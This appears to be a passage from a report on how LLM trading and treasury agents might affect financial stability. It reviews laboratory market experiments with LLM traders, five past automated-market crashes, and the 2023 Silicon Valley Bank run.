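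Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, tested a common signal by giving the same corporate announcement to five agents from each of three model families in one simulated market and varying only its presentation. When news of layoffs came with an explanation, the agents running on Mistral's model traded on 75% of their opportunities, up from 14%. Their share of all orders in that round rose from 17.5% to 57%. Across six further events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable opinion to identical facts shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from one family to another. The shift was 14% in a repeat with different wording.

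Three model families were equally represented in this market, but one placed more than half the orders on the layoff news. Counting the models that firms have installed is therefore a poor way for a supervisor to predict which will trade on a given day, since the wording of a press release can be enough to change the mix of models that trades.

### Markets where the value is known

Crashes often follow prices that have risen too far, so it matters whether AI traders inflate prices. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a classic laboratory design that reliably produces bubbles among people. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash, and trading lasts 30 rounds. Each round, a share pays an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenter redeems every share for 14. Since 14 in cash also earns 0.7 per round, a share is worth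 14 throughout.

The researchers ran 19 markets with human traders and three markets for each of six LLMs. Each LLM market had 20 copies of the same model. The average price in the human markets was typically about 21 away from the true value of 14. The typical gap was 5.1 for GPT-3.5, 4.2 for Grok-2, 2.4 for Mistral Large, 1.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.9 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper. Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced small bubbles that burst.

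Gemini's error was in the opposite direction, and it is the most interesting of the six for understanding fire sales. Its markets traded well below 14 before recovering. Any of the 20 copies could have profited by buying, but they didn't buy enough to correct the price, presumably because they all made the same misjudgement. A person or a different model might have bought more.

When Henning and colleagues put four copies of each model into one market, two of three runs stayed near the redemption value of 14, and the third produced a bubble with a lower peak than in the human markets. The design makes it easy for an LLM to do well, though, because the prompt includes the redemption value and warns that shares bought for more than 14 late in the game may fetch only 14. Few real assets come with a guaranteed final price. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) documents two human habits among LLM traders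 in this kind of market. They tend to expect recent price trends to continue, and they show the disposition effect, meaning they are reluctant to sell at a loss but ready to sell at a gain.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a more realistic exchange, where unfilled orders wait in an order book. Eight GPT-4o agents traded a share worth 28. Their prompts assigned them roles: two ordinary investors, two optimists, two speculators and two market makers. When the price started at 14, it rose to around 28, but when it started at 56, it was still far above 28 after 15 rounds. The mix of roles probably explains part of this difference, since it included optimists but no pessimists. The paper also shows only one price path for each starting point, so the difference may not be reliable.

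Lopez-Lira's agents followed their assigned strategies even when doing so lost them money. This is mostly an advantage for a firm, but an agent told to sell after a 10% loss would presumably sell at any price. Lopez-Lira warns that similar models with similar prompts could make destabilising trades without coordinating, and this kind of obedience is one way that could happen.

### Markets driven by forecasts

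In real markets, the price also depends on what traders expect the price to be. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, isolated this effect in markets where six agents do nothing but forecast the next price, for 50 periods. In one type of market, high forecasts raise the price:

price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) + a little noise

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is about 60, and this is the only forecast that proves exactly right on average. But if everyone forecasts 80, the price comes out at about 79, so even a badly wrong forecast nearly makes itself true. In the other type of market, high forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect high prices plant too much:

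price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + a little noise

A forecast of 80 now produces a price of about 41, and the forecasters quickly learn that they were wrong.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as price forecasters. Like people, both models followed trends when forecasts were self-fulfilling (high forecasts raised the price) and ignored them when forecasts were self-correcting (high forecasts lowered it). In the self-correcting markets, people settled near a price of 60 within about ten periods, GPT-4 within 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 after about 25. In the self-fulfilling markets, GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced long swings that looked like bubbles. The agents' forecasting rules also varied less than people's.

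One of the GPT-3.5 bubbles ended almost by accident. All six agents had been forecasting further rises when one lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though its written reasoning still predicted an increase. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the randomness setting. The price stopped rising, the other agents gradually responded, and eventually all six forecasts fell with the price. Fire sales and runs are self-fulfilling in the same way, so a similar error could in principle start one.

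In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar market with 15 newer and more varied LLMs. Six agents again forecast prices for 50 periods, and the price was the sum of their average forecast and a dividend of 3, divided by 1.05. The asset was worth 60, and no forecast could exceed 1,000. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row.

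| Forecasters (six of the same kind) | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 of 6 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
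| Ten other models | 0 of 124 | 95 or less | – | – |

Bubbles among LLM traders generally grew faster than those among human traders, but most deflated more slowly. So the table doesn't support the idea that AI crashes must be faster than human ones, at least when the experiment sets the pace of trading for every agent.

Models of middling ability produced most of the bubbles. Weaker models didn't extrapolate strongly enough to inflate the price, while GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash calculated that the asset was worth 60 and forecast prices at or very near that. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when Saxena and colleagues switched off its reasoning.

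Some of the good results may come from memory of the original human experiment, which dates from 2008. When asked, all three models in the well-behaved group showed some knowledge of the experiment or its results. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes mentioned the price formula, which wasn't in its prompt. But o3 also recognised the experiment and still produced a bubble every time, so recognition alone doesn't explain the good results.

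### What happens when models mix

Saxena and colleagues also ran 50 markets that differed only in their random seed, each with one agent from each of six models. In markets with only one model, two of the six (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think) always produced bubbles and the other four never did. The mixed markets produced a bubble in 52% of runs. In 12% of runs, prices were fairly calm for the first 25 periods and a bubble formed afterwards.

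The mixed market was somewhat more likely to have a bubble than a market made up entirely of one of the six models, picked at random, which would have a one-in-three chance. It was much less likely to have one than a market of Qwen3-14B alone, and much more likely than a market of Gemini 3 Flash alone. Mixing also made the outcome harder to predict, which is a problem for anyone trying to certify a market as safe by testing each model separately. But this was only one mixture, and others might behave differently.

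Saxena and colleagues put one calm agent (Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini) into a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. It began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. Agents earn money only if their forecasts land within 7 of the actual price, so an agent that is right about the asset's value earns nothing if the others' forecasts keep the price far from it.

GPT-5 Mini adapted by blending its old forecast with the trend, which slowed the bubble. The price took 9.2 periods to peak, compared with 6.6 when all six agents were Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Flash instead tried to predict what the others would forecast. It earned 536 per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini, and the price peaked after only 6.1 periods. This differs from Hansen and Lee's result, in which the models did not account for what other traders knew. At least one newer LLM takes other traders' behavior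 into account, and this made the market in this experiment more volatile.

Incentives probably explain much of the difference between Saxena's markets and Henning's. In Henning's, a trader who refuses to pay more than 14 keeps earning interest and can wait for the redemption. In Saxena's, an agent that sticks to 60 during a bubble earns nothing. Professional fund managers are in between, because clients may leave a manager who misses a long rise, even if the manager is right about how it will end.

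There is less evidence from agents trading real money. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that traded crypto assets for users, who steered them with sliders and written strategies. All the agents ran on one Qwen model. Their behavior still varied, but at times attention to an asset drew more attention to it, much as in ordinary speculation. The shared model, similar prompts and a common view of the market probably amplified these episodes, but the researchers couldn't separate the causes.

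### Borrowing, redemptions and margin calls

These experiments make it hard to argue that LLMs naturally herd or that they inflate bubbles whenever they trade. The more capable models price an asset well when its value is easy to work out and trading on that value pays, but they can join or even speed up a bubble when matching the crowd pays better. The experiments don't show whether LLMs would all sell at once in a crisis, because none of these laboratory markets forces anyone to sell.

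In Hansen and Lee's game, each trader sells at most one unit, to a market maker that never runs out of money. Henning's traders can't borrow, and their orders must be within 20% of the last price, so the price can't collapse in a single round. Lopez-Lira also bars borrowing. He describes a 100-round scenario in which the stress consists of clashing beliefs and unequal resources, but reports no results from it. In the forecasting markets, nobody owns anything they could sell.

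Borrowing can force investors to sell an asset regardless of what they think it is worth, as with the indebted funds described earlier. One of Henning's Claude agents might know that a share was worth 14 and still have to sell it at 11 to meet a margin call, a lender's demand for more cash or collateral after assets bought on credit fall in price.

A fund manager facing redemptions is in the same position, because clients choose when to leave. The fund game with 30 AI investors tested the clients' decisions, but it used a fixed formula for the cost of selling. In a real crisis, the fund would sell into a market where other AI traders might be buying, waiting or facing redemptions of their own. No experiment described here combines client redemptions with a market of AI traders.

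The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a simulated market in which LLM agents manage portfolios. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the simulation will compare these agents with managers that follow fixed rules. It will examine how the LLM agents interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less correlated. A poster for the project adds two aims that are more relevant to runs: examining how stress amplifies the agents' behavior, and testing interventions to shape it. At its last update, on June 4, 2026, the project was still under way, with a proof of concept and a report planned but no results published. Neither description mentions borrowing, redemptions or margin calls, so it isn't clear whether the agents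 will face constraints that force them to sell.

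## Past crashes in automated markets

Investors in real markets have often had to sell regardless of what they thought the asset was worth, a situation the laboratory markets leave out. Software did much of the trading in five well-documented crashes between 1987 and 2025. The software mostly followed fixed rules, so these crashes can't show how LLM agents would behave, but they do show which of the four links from a signal to a run have held in practice.

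The five crashes involved three separate causes, though people tend to blame them all on "algorithms". Investors with similar positions lose money on the same price move, even if they chose those positions for different reasons. Investors with similar rules sell on the same trigger, even if they own different things. Prices can also collapse because buyers withdraw, even when sellers do nothing unusual. A greater variety of AI models might help with similar rules, but it wouldn't change what funds already own or replace buyers who withdraw.

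### October 1987: one selling rule at many funds

In the 1980s, many large investors adopted portfolio insurance, a strategy that used computer models to set the balance between stocks and cash. The models lowered the target share of stocks as prices fell and raised it as prices rose (Carlson, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, 2007).

Suppose a fund of $100 million wants to keep at least $80 million. Its rule is to hold three times the amount by which its value exceeds $80 million in stocks, which is $60 million at the start. If stocks fall 10%, the fund is worth $94 million and the rule allows only $42 million in stocks. It still holds $54 million in stocks, so it sells $12 million. This rule protects a single fund well enough, but if many large funds follow it, their sales help cause the next fall.

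Prices began to slide on Wednesday, October 14, 1987, after news of a large trade deficit and of a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday evening the S&P 500 share index had fallen more than 9% in a week, and portfolio insurers had sold less than their models required. Some aggressive institutions guessed that more sales were coming and sold first. On October 12, the Wall Street Journal had printed a warning about such a rout.

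On Monday, October 19, 1987, stock index futures, which are contracts that rise and fall with an index, opened on time to heavy selling. Portfolio insurers preferred them to shares because they were cheaper to trade. At 10:00, stocks making up 30% of the S&P 500's value still hadn't opened, so the published index was partly out of date. Traders who profit from price gaps between futures and shares ordered sales of shares, found that the true prices were far lower than the quoted ones, and bought futures to cover themselves. Their buying caused a short rally, but renewed selling by portfolio insurers and others overwhelmed it. The S&P 500 fell about 20% that day, and its futures fell 29%.

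Portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of the day's futures sales, excluding those by market makers. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) describes a "cascade theory", perhaps the most widely held view of the crash, in which insurers' sales pushed down futures prices, arbitrage spread the fall to shares, and lower share prices prompted more insurance sales. Not all the official investigators accepted this. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, found that portfolio insurance was only one of many sources of selling. The acting chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, said that the trading patterns in its data didn't fit the theory. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, was more critical of the insurers, pointing out that other investors had a reason not to buy because they couldn't tell how much selling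 the models still required.

A 40% share is large enough to have made the fall worse but too small to explain all of it. The economist Robert Shiller surveyed market participants soon afterwards, and many said they had reacted more to the price movements than to any particular news. People were therefore responding to the same signal as the models, even without software.

The most relevant part of this for treasury agents is that some institutions sold ahead of the insurers. If many companies withdraw from a bank when its rating drops below the same minimum, anyone who knows about the rule has a reason to withdraw before the downgrade. This can happen even if the companies act slowly, as it did with portfolio insurers, who ran their models only periodically and traded in batches.

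### August 2007: different funds with the same holdings

During the week of August 6, 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to pick stocks suffered unprecedented losses. The funds bought stocks that the models ranked as attractive and sold short those ranked as unattractive, borrowing shares and selling them with a plan to buy them back for less. Gains and losses from a rise or fall in the whole market should roughly cancel out in such a portfolio.

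In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggest that the losses at quantitative funds that month began when someone quickly closed the positions in at least one large quantitative portfolio. They think the seller was probably a fund with several strategies, or a financial firm trading its own money, that had to meet a margin call or cut its risk.

When a fund closes a long-short stock portfolio, it sells the stocks it owns and buys back the ones it has shorted, which moves both prices against anyone with similar holdings. For example, a fund with $100 million of capital might own $400 million of stocks and short another $400 million. If the stocks it owns fall 2% and the ones it has shorted rise 2%, it loses $16 million, or 16% of its capital, on a day when the market as a whole hasn't moved. Its lenders or its own risk limits may then force it to close positions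 too, causing further losses at similar funds.

In a later paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to date the selling. They found a brief burst from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on August 1 and a longer one from the opening until 1:00 p.m. on August 6. From August 8, market makers temporarily withdrew capital, so funds that were still selling had fewer buyers. The strategies rebounded sharply on August 10, but a fund that had already closed its positions would have missed the recovery.

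Khandani and Lo inferred this from simulated portfolios and market data, since they couldn't see who was selling or why. Their account fits the timing well, and the quick rebound is hard to explain if the stocks had simply lost their value. If they are right, most of the losses happened because the funds held similar positions, even if they shared no software. Their models had probably found the same patterns in the same historical data.

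These funds sold over several days in response to their own losses, without a public announcement prompting them all to sell at once. A supervisor who looked only for shared AI vendors or identical rules would miss this kind of danger. It could also be concentrated in a single asset. In the trading experiment by Fayaz and colleagues, isolated agents on the same model held mostly different stocks, but all fifty Opus agents bought TSMC.

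### May 6, 2010: an order that ignored the price

The Flash Crash of 2010 gave its name to events in which prices move violently and mostly recover soon afterwards. Worries about European government debt had already pulled US shares down by about 2.5% that day. Standing orders to buy E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500, had also shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by early afternoon, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the joint report by the CFTC and the SEC.

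At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm that sold an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to the regulators' description quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

Trading volume is a poor measure of how many buyers there are. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a rule that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the rule will sell 4,500, although no new buyer has appeared.

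High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, passed contracts among themselves. They first bought about 3,300 more than they sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 in total, and futures fell about 3%. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The price dropped another 1.7% in those seconds, and standing buy orders fell to $58 million.

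The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by that point, while buyers grew scarce and the price crashed. It sold the rest by 2:51, after buyers had returned, and the price rose during those sales.

A separate collapse in individual shares lasted until about 3:00. Sharp price moves had automatically paused many trading firms' systems, and staff had to decide whether to switch them back on. They worried that the data might be wrong or that the exchanges might cancel trades later. Prices were falling across so many types of assets that some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Several firms stopped buying. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. By 3:08 most prices were close to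 normal.

Researchers still disagree about what turned a large order into a crash. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account that traded the contract and found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days, keeping their holdings small. Slower market makers did change how they traded. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts during the fall than long-term buyers bought. High-frequency traders therefore didn't leave the market, but they had never been willing to hold anything close to the amount on sale.

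In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen argue that arbitrage between markets broke down. Traders normally buy cheap futures and sell the matching shares or funds, which lets a large seller in one market reach buyers in another. Without this trading, the seller had to rely only on buyers of futures. Their explanation is compatible with the finding about high-frequency traders, and both studies point to a shortage of buyers.

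According to the regulators' report, trading firms had written their own pause rules using different combinations of market signals, yet many of the rules took effect within minutes of one another. This is directly relevant to AI agents because the firms paused together even though they used different software and did not copy one another. A pause by one firm is prudent and harmless, but when many firms pause at once, the market loses its buyers.

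### October 15, 2014: a swing without news

The US government bond market had a similar episode in the opposite direction. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so the price jumped by roughly 1.4% and then fell. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 0.37 points. The daily range had been wider only three times since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement.

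The U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC published the findings of their investigation in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). Retail sales figures released at 8:30 that morning were slightly weak, but they were too ordinary and came out too early to explain what happened at 9:33.

Similar positions contributed to the day's volatility. Many funds using borrowed money had bet on rising interest rates, and as rates fell they closed those bets by buying, which pushed rates down further. But much of this happened in the two weeks before October 15, and positions changed only modestly during the twelve minutes. The agencies also found no direct link between the swing and any large order.

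A lack of liquidity is the better explanation, although the agencies did not name a single cause. Standing orders had fallen sharply in the hour before the swing. During the swing, banks that deal in bonds widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time they offered few or no bonds in the main electronic market. High-speed trading firms kept their quotes close together but offered smaller amounts. A supervisor who looked only at those firms' quoted prices would have thought the market was healthy, even though an ordinary order could move the price much further than usual.

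Trading never stopped and volume reached a record, but as in 2010, high volume did not mean the market was deep. The episode gives little support to the idea that a shared rule caused a stampede, because nobody has identified such a rule or even a signal that could have triggered it.

### October 10, 2025: when the exchange does the selling

Crypto exchanges apply the same selling rule to every customer who borrows. Most trading with borrowed money on these exchanges uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to control a $10,000 position. A 10% fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange's software might close the position after a 9% fall, regardless of the trader's opinion of the coin or any plan to wait.

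On October 10, 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on China and export controls on software. Bloomberg's *Trump Tariffs Upend Crypto Market, Trigger Record Liquidations* (2025) reported that Bitcoin fell more than 12%. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reported that it fell from a high of about $122,600 to a low of about $104,800, and that one smaller coin briefly dropped from $4 to $0.001 on the exchange Binance.

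The forced closures were widely reported to total more than $19 billion in about a day. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025), AMINA Bank's *Market Update* (2025) and CoinShares all give this figure, but they appear to repeat an industry tally rather than make separate counts. The figure measures the size of the positions closed, not the money lost. In Chitra's example, the trader would lose $1,000 but add $10,000 to the total.

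The exchange Hyperliquid publishes every forced trade, which allows a partial check of the $19 billion figure. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) counts $733 million in forced sales that reached the exchange's order book after the crash began. The exchange's backstop took over the other 63% of the total, which implies about $2 billion in all. The public record therefore confirms roughly a tenth of the $19 billion. The rest is plausible but can't be verified from one exchange's published trades.

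Garcia Seuma also measured how strongly these sales fed on themselves, using the ratio

new forced sales per dollar of forced sales = price fall per dollar sold × forced sales per unit of price fall

In the first half hour on Hyperliquid, $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33%, which forced another $19.5 million of sales, a ratio of 0.195. With each round of sales forcing another, the total came to $100 million ÷ (1 − 0.195) = $124 million. The selling would sustain itself only if the ratio reached 1, and it stayed below 0.2. About 88% of the sales that reached the order book came within 30 minutes. Most positions seem to have closed because the initial shock, rather than other customers' liquidations on the exchange, pushed the price past their limits.

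This result is surprising for an event routinely called a cascade, and it may not hold for the market as a whole. Traders keep prices nearly equal across exchanges, so a forced sale on one can trigger another elsewhere, and Garcia Seuma measured only what happened within Hyperliquid. The exchange's backstop also kept the ratio down. Of the $641 million in forced sales in the worst minute, it absorbed $576 million that would otherwise have hit the order book. An exchange without such a backstop might have had a much stronger chain reaction.

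Buyers withdrew here too. Between 21:20 and 22:10 UTC, each dollar of forced selling moved the price about six times as much as it had in the preceding half hour. But by then few remaining positions were close enough to the market price to be forcibly sold, which is probably why the selling died down even though the market had become more fragile.

Sometimes the price falls too fast for a liquidation to work. If it drops 12% before the software can act, the trader in Chitra's example has lost $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short. When its reserves can't cover these shortfalls, the exchange closes the positions of profitable traders on the other side and uses part of their profits. Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way within 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) describes waves of these closures within five minutes, including $177 million mostly in smaller coins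 and then $387 million mostly in Bitcoin and other large coins. A trader who had hedged could therefore lose the hedge during the crash.

### Which links held

| Episode | Shared signal | Similar decisions | Fast authority to act | Losses that caused more selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Falling prices | Same rule at many funds | Partly, through batches of orders | Yes, but investigators disputed how much |
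| 2007 | Losses on the same stocks | Similar positions | Partly, over hours and days | Probably |
| 2010 | Falling futures prices | Similar decisions to stop buying | Yes | Yes, for minutes |
| 2014 | None found | Banks and high-speed firms both offered less | Yes | None found |
| 2025 | Tariff news, then prices | Same type of rule, imposed by exchanges | Yes | Weak on Hyperliquid, unknown between exchanges |

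Trading speed alone explains little of the harm done in past crashes. The largest one-day fall in a major share index happened in 1987, when automated trading rules ran in batches, and the fastest swing, in 2014, had little lasting effect on prices. When many investors made the same decision, they did more harm if they had borrowed, because their debts left them unable to wait.

In all five cases, traders willing to take the other side became scarce. Sellers were scarce in 2014, and buyers were scarce in the other four. This kind of shortage may be the most important thing to watch for in markets with AI agents. Most laboratory studies test whether AI traders would sell together. These crashes suggest also testing whether the agents that normally buy would all stop at once, which requires much less agreement. An agent can stop buying because it sees a reason to sell, because its data look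 wrong or because it is unsure, so agents with different views can still stop at the same time.

### Why prices recover and failed banks don't

A falling share price eventually attracts buyers, because each drop makes the share a better bargain for anyone who thinks its value hasn't changed. Bank withdrawals instead encourage more withdrawals, because a depositor who stays gets no such bargain, and each withdrawal that forces the bank to sell loans leaves less for those who remain.

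The example bank from the start of the report became insolvent after $40 million of withdrawals, because it had to sell $40 million of loans for $30 million. It would still be insolvent if loan prices returned to normal an hour later, because it would no longer own the loans it sold. Depositors who didn't withdraw during the run could therefore lose money even after prices recovered, whereas shareholders who held their shares throughout the Flash Crash lost practically nothing.

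Recovery also takes longer when the shock includes real news or uses up the buyers' capital. Neither the 2014 swing nor the 2010 crash followed news that justified such a move. The swing reversed in 12 minutes, and the crash had mostly reversed 36 minutes after the large order began. The funds of 2007 had to wait days for a recovery. Bitcoin had recovered to about $115,000 by October 15, 2025, according to AMINA Bank, but FTI Consulting describes the crash as the start of a broader sell-off that continued into December. Traders whose positions the software had closed missed the rebound, even if their losses would otherwise have been brief.

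A market crash can also turn into a run if it threatens the institutions that settle trades. After the crash of October 19, 1987, losing traders owed the Chicago Mercantile Exchange about ten times the usual margin payments. The exchange collected from the losers before it paid the winners, so some of the people best placed to buy couldn't yet use their gains. When two of its members hadn't received their money by noon the next day, false rumours spread that the exchange was insolvent, and some investors stopped trading there.

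As the market collapsed, banks had to decide whether to lend to securities firms that were losing money. Each bank had a reason to hold back, like a nervous depositor. The Federal Reserve publicly promised to supply cash, and its officials telephoned senior bankers to urge them to keep lending. Carlson cites a newspaper report that, after one such call, Citicorp's lending to securities firms rose to $1.4 billion on October 20, 1987, compared with its usual $200 million to $400 million. Prices might have recovered without the loans, but some firms would have defaulted first. It is unclear how an official could make such an appeal to AI agents with fixed lending limits.

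### What a reasoning agent could change

Of the problems in these crashes, trading rules that ignore their own effects on the market are the easiest to improve on. An LLM agent handling the 2010 order could have noticed that prices were plunging and slowed down, as long as its owner had asked for a good price as well as a completed sale. Within the previous year, the same fund company had taken five hours to execute an order at least as large, using people as well as algorithms.

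A reasoning agent could also work out that other investors were being forced to sell, and buy from them, but it would need to be confident that bad news hadn't caused the fall. In 2010, some of the staff deciding whether to restart their paused systems lacked that confidence, because they saw many kinds of securities falling at once and feared that something terrible had happened. An LLM agent that searched for news at 2:45 p.m. and found none might conclude that the fall was mechanical, or that the news hadn't reached it yet. Copies of the same model could well choose the same explanation.

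Better reasoning might lead some agents to sell earlier. The institutions that sold ahead of portfolio insurers in 1987 understood the market better than those that waited, and they made the fall worse. Crypto exchanges publish their liquidation rules, so a capable agent could estimate the price at which forced sales would begin and try to sell first. In the forecasting markets run by Saxena and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict what the other agents would do, and the bubble peaked sooner than it did without that model.

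Fixed rules such as portfolio insurance trigger sales only after a price falls, whereas an LLM agent can react to the news that precedes the fall. In October 2025, the exchange closed each borrower's position when the price passed that borrower's limit, which spread the closures over about half an hour. Agents that read the tariff announcement before the fall might all have sold immediately. This could have been better for them, since they would have reduced their debts before the exchange forced them to, but it would have concentrated the selling in a shorter time.

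An LLM agent would have little to decide during some of these crashes. A margin call has to be met, and the exchange's software closes a position without the approval of the borrower's agent. The seconds when prices moved most sharply in the Flash Crash would probably be over before a language model had finished reasoning. The agent could have more influence beforehand, by borrowing less, or in the minutes afterwards, by deciding whether to start buying again. Replaying these crashes to LLM agents would only roughly test what they would choose, because their training data includes how each crash ended.

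## Past runs by corporate treasurers and other large depositors

Companies and other large investors were pulling their cash out of banks and funds at the same time as one another long before AI agents could do it for them. In the fastest recent case, they withdrew a quarter of a bank's deposits in one day and had scheduled withdrawals of most of the rest for the next. The question is therefore how much worse treasury agents could make runs that are already fast.

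### Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly technology and life-science companies, many of them start-ups. Barr (2023) told Congress on behalf of the Federal Reserve, in *Bank Oversight*, that such companies generally have no operating revenue, so they keep large bank balances to cover payroll and bills. Companies funded by venture capital held more than half of the deposits. About 94% of deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with an average of 41% at similar large banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

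The bank had put much of this money into long-term mortgage bonds with government or agency backing. Default was unlikely, but the bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The bank's capital ratio of 12% still looked better than its peers' 10%, because the rules let it leave out unrealised losses on some securities. On March 1, 2023, 23 of the 24 stock analysts covering the company rated it "buy" or "hold".

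On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from shareholders. It also said that two rating agencies were considering negative action. On Thursday, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, according to a regulatory filing cited in *$42 billion in one day* (Weinstein, 2023). That was 25% of deposits, and customers had scheduled withdrawals of another 62% for Friday, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023). California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning.

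Many of these customers had the same advisers. On March 9, several venture capital firms emailed and texted the companies they had invested in to advise them to withdraw, according to Financial History (2023). Barr said that depositors with these ties "essentially acted together". Even start-up managers who knew nothing about mortgage bonds could have good reason to follow their main investor, especially if they guessed that other start-ups were getting the same message. The shared AI model in the earlier example with ninety depositors had the same effect, because many depositors acted on one opinion.

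Social media spread the alarm beyond these private messages. *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* (Cookson and Schiller, 2023) reports that tweets with the bank's stock ticker jumped at about 9 a.m. Eastern time on March 9, roughly two and a half hours before tweets with its name. Investors, who use tickers, were apparently discussing the bank before the general public.

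*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) examines the effect on other banks. Those with high exposure to Twitter before the crisis lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run. Among banks that already had the classic weaknesses, those with more Twitter exposure also had larger deposit outflows that quarter. The amount of attention a bank received predicted its losses hour by hour, but negative sentiment did not amplify the risk. This fits the theory of public signals, in which depositors worry about what others have seen as well as about the bank. But most of these results concern share prices, which can plunge without depositors leaving.

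### Twenty-two runs and two failures

*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) measured runs more directly, using confidential data on transfers between US banks. It counted a run if a bank's net outflow on any day from March 9 to March 14 was more than five standard deviations above its daily average for the previous year. A bank whose daily flows average zero with a standard deviation of $20 million would need to lose over $100 million in a day. Of the 663 banks studied, 22 met this test, while only two banks failed during those days.

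A small number of large depositors withdrew most of the money. On the days of the runs, the value of payments leaving the affected banks rose by about 300%, but the number of payments rose by only about 20%. At Signature Bank, the other bank that failed, depositors took out $18.6 billion in just 1,600 withdrawals, an average of $11.6 million each. The researchers found almost no sign of a run in the separate system that carries payrolls and most household transfers.

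Households might also have run if the crisis had lasted longer. On Sunday, March 12, the government guaranteed all deposits at the two failed banks, which may have reassured households. Large depositors still ran on 19 of the 22 banks on Monday. Money left throughout the day, so the withdrawals were not just orders placed over the weekend.

Banks with less capital and more concentrated uninsured deposits were more likely to suffer a run, but many banks with worse figures did not. Banks with publicly traded shares were much more likely to suffer one, presumably because everyone can see a share price fall. But a falling share price is an unreliable warning, since only nine of 30 banks whose shares lost more than 20% had a run.

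Most of the affected banks survived because they borrowed. The median run bank lost deposits worth 4.0% of its assets in a week, while the median increase in borrowing was 4.5%. Cipriani and colleagues found no material change in these banks' holdings of securities, so the banks mostly avoided the last of the four links from a signal to a run, in which withdrawals force sales at a loss. By the end of June, the average survivor had recovered its lost deposits but was paying significantly higher interest.

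Older evidence also suggests that runs seldom destroy sound banks. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) studied US runs from 1863 to 1934 and found that a run led to failure only where the bank was already weak. If that still holds, AI agents that all misjudged a healthy bank would do costly damage but would not make it fail. But to borrow during a run, a bank needs preparation as well as sound assets. Silicon Valley Bank had not tested its access to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending in 2022 and lacked the right collateral arrangements when the run began. The Federal Reserve thinks better arrangements would probably not have saved the bank, though they could have made its failure more orderly.

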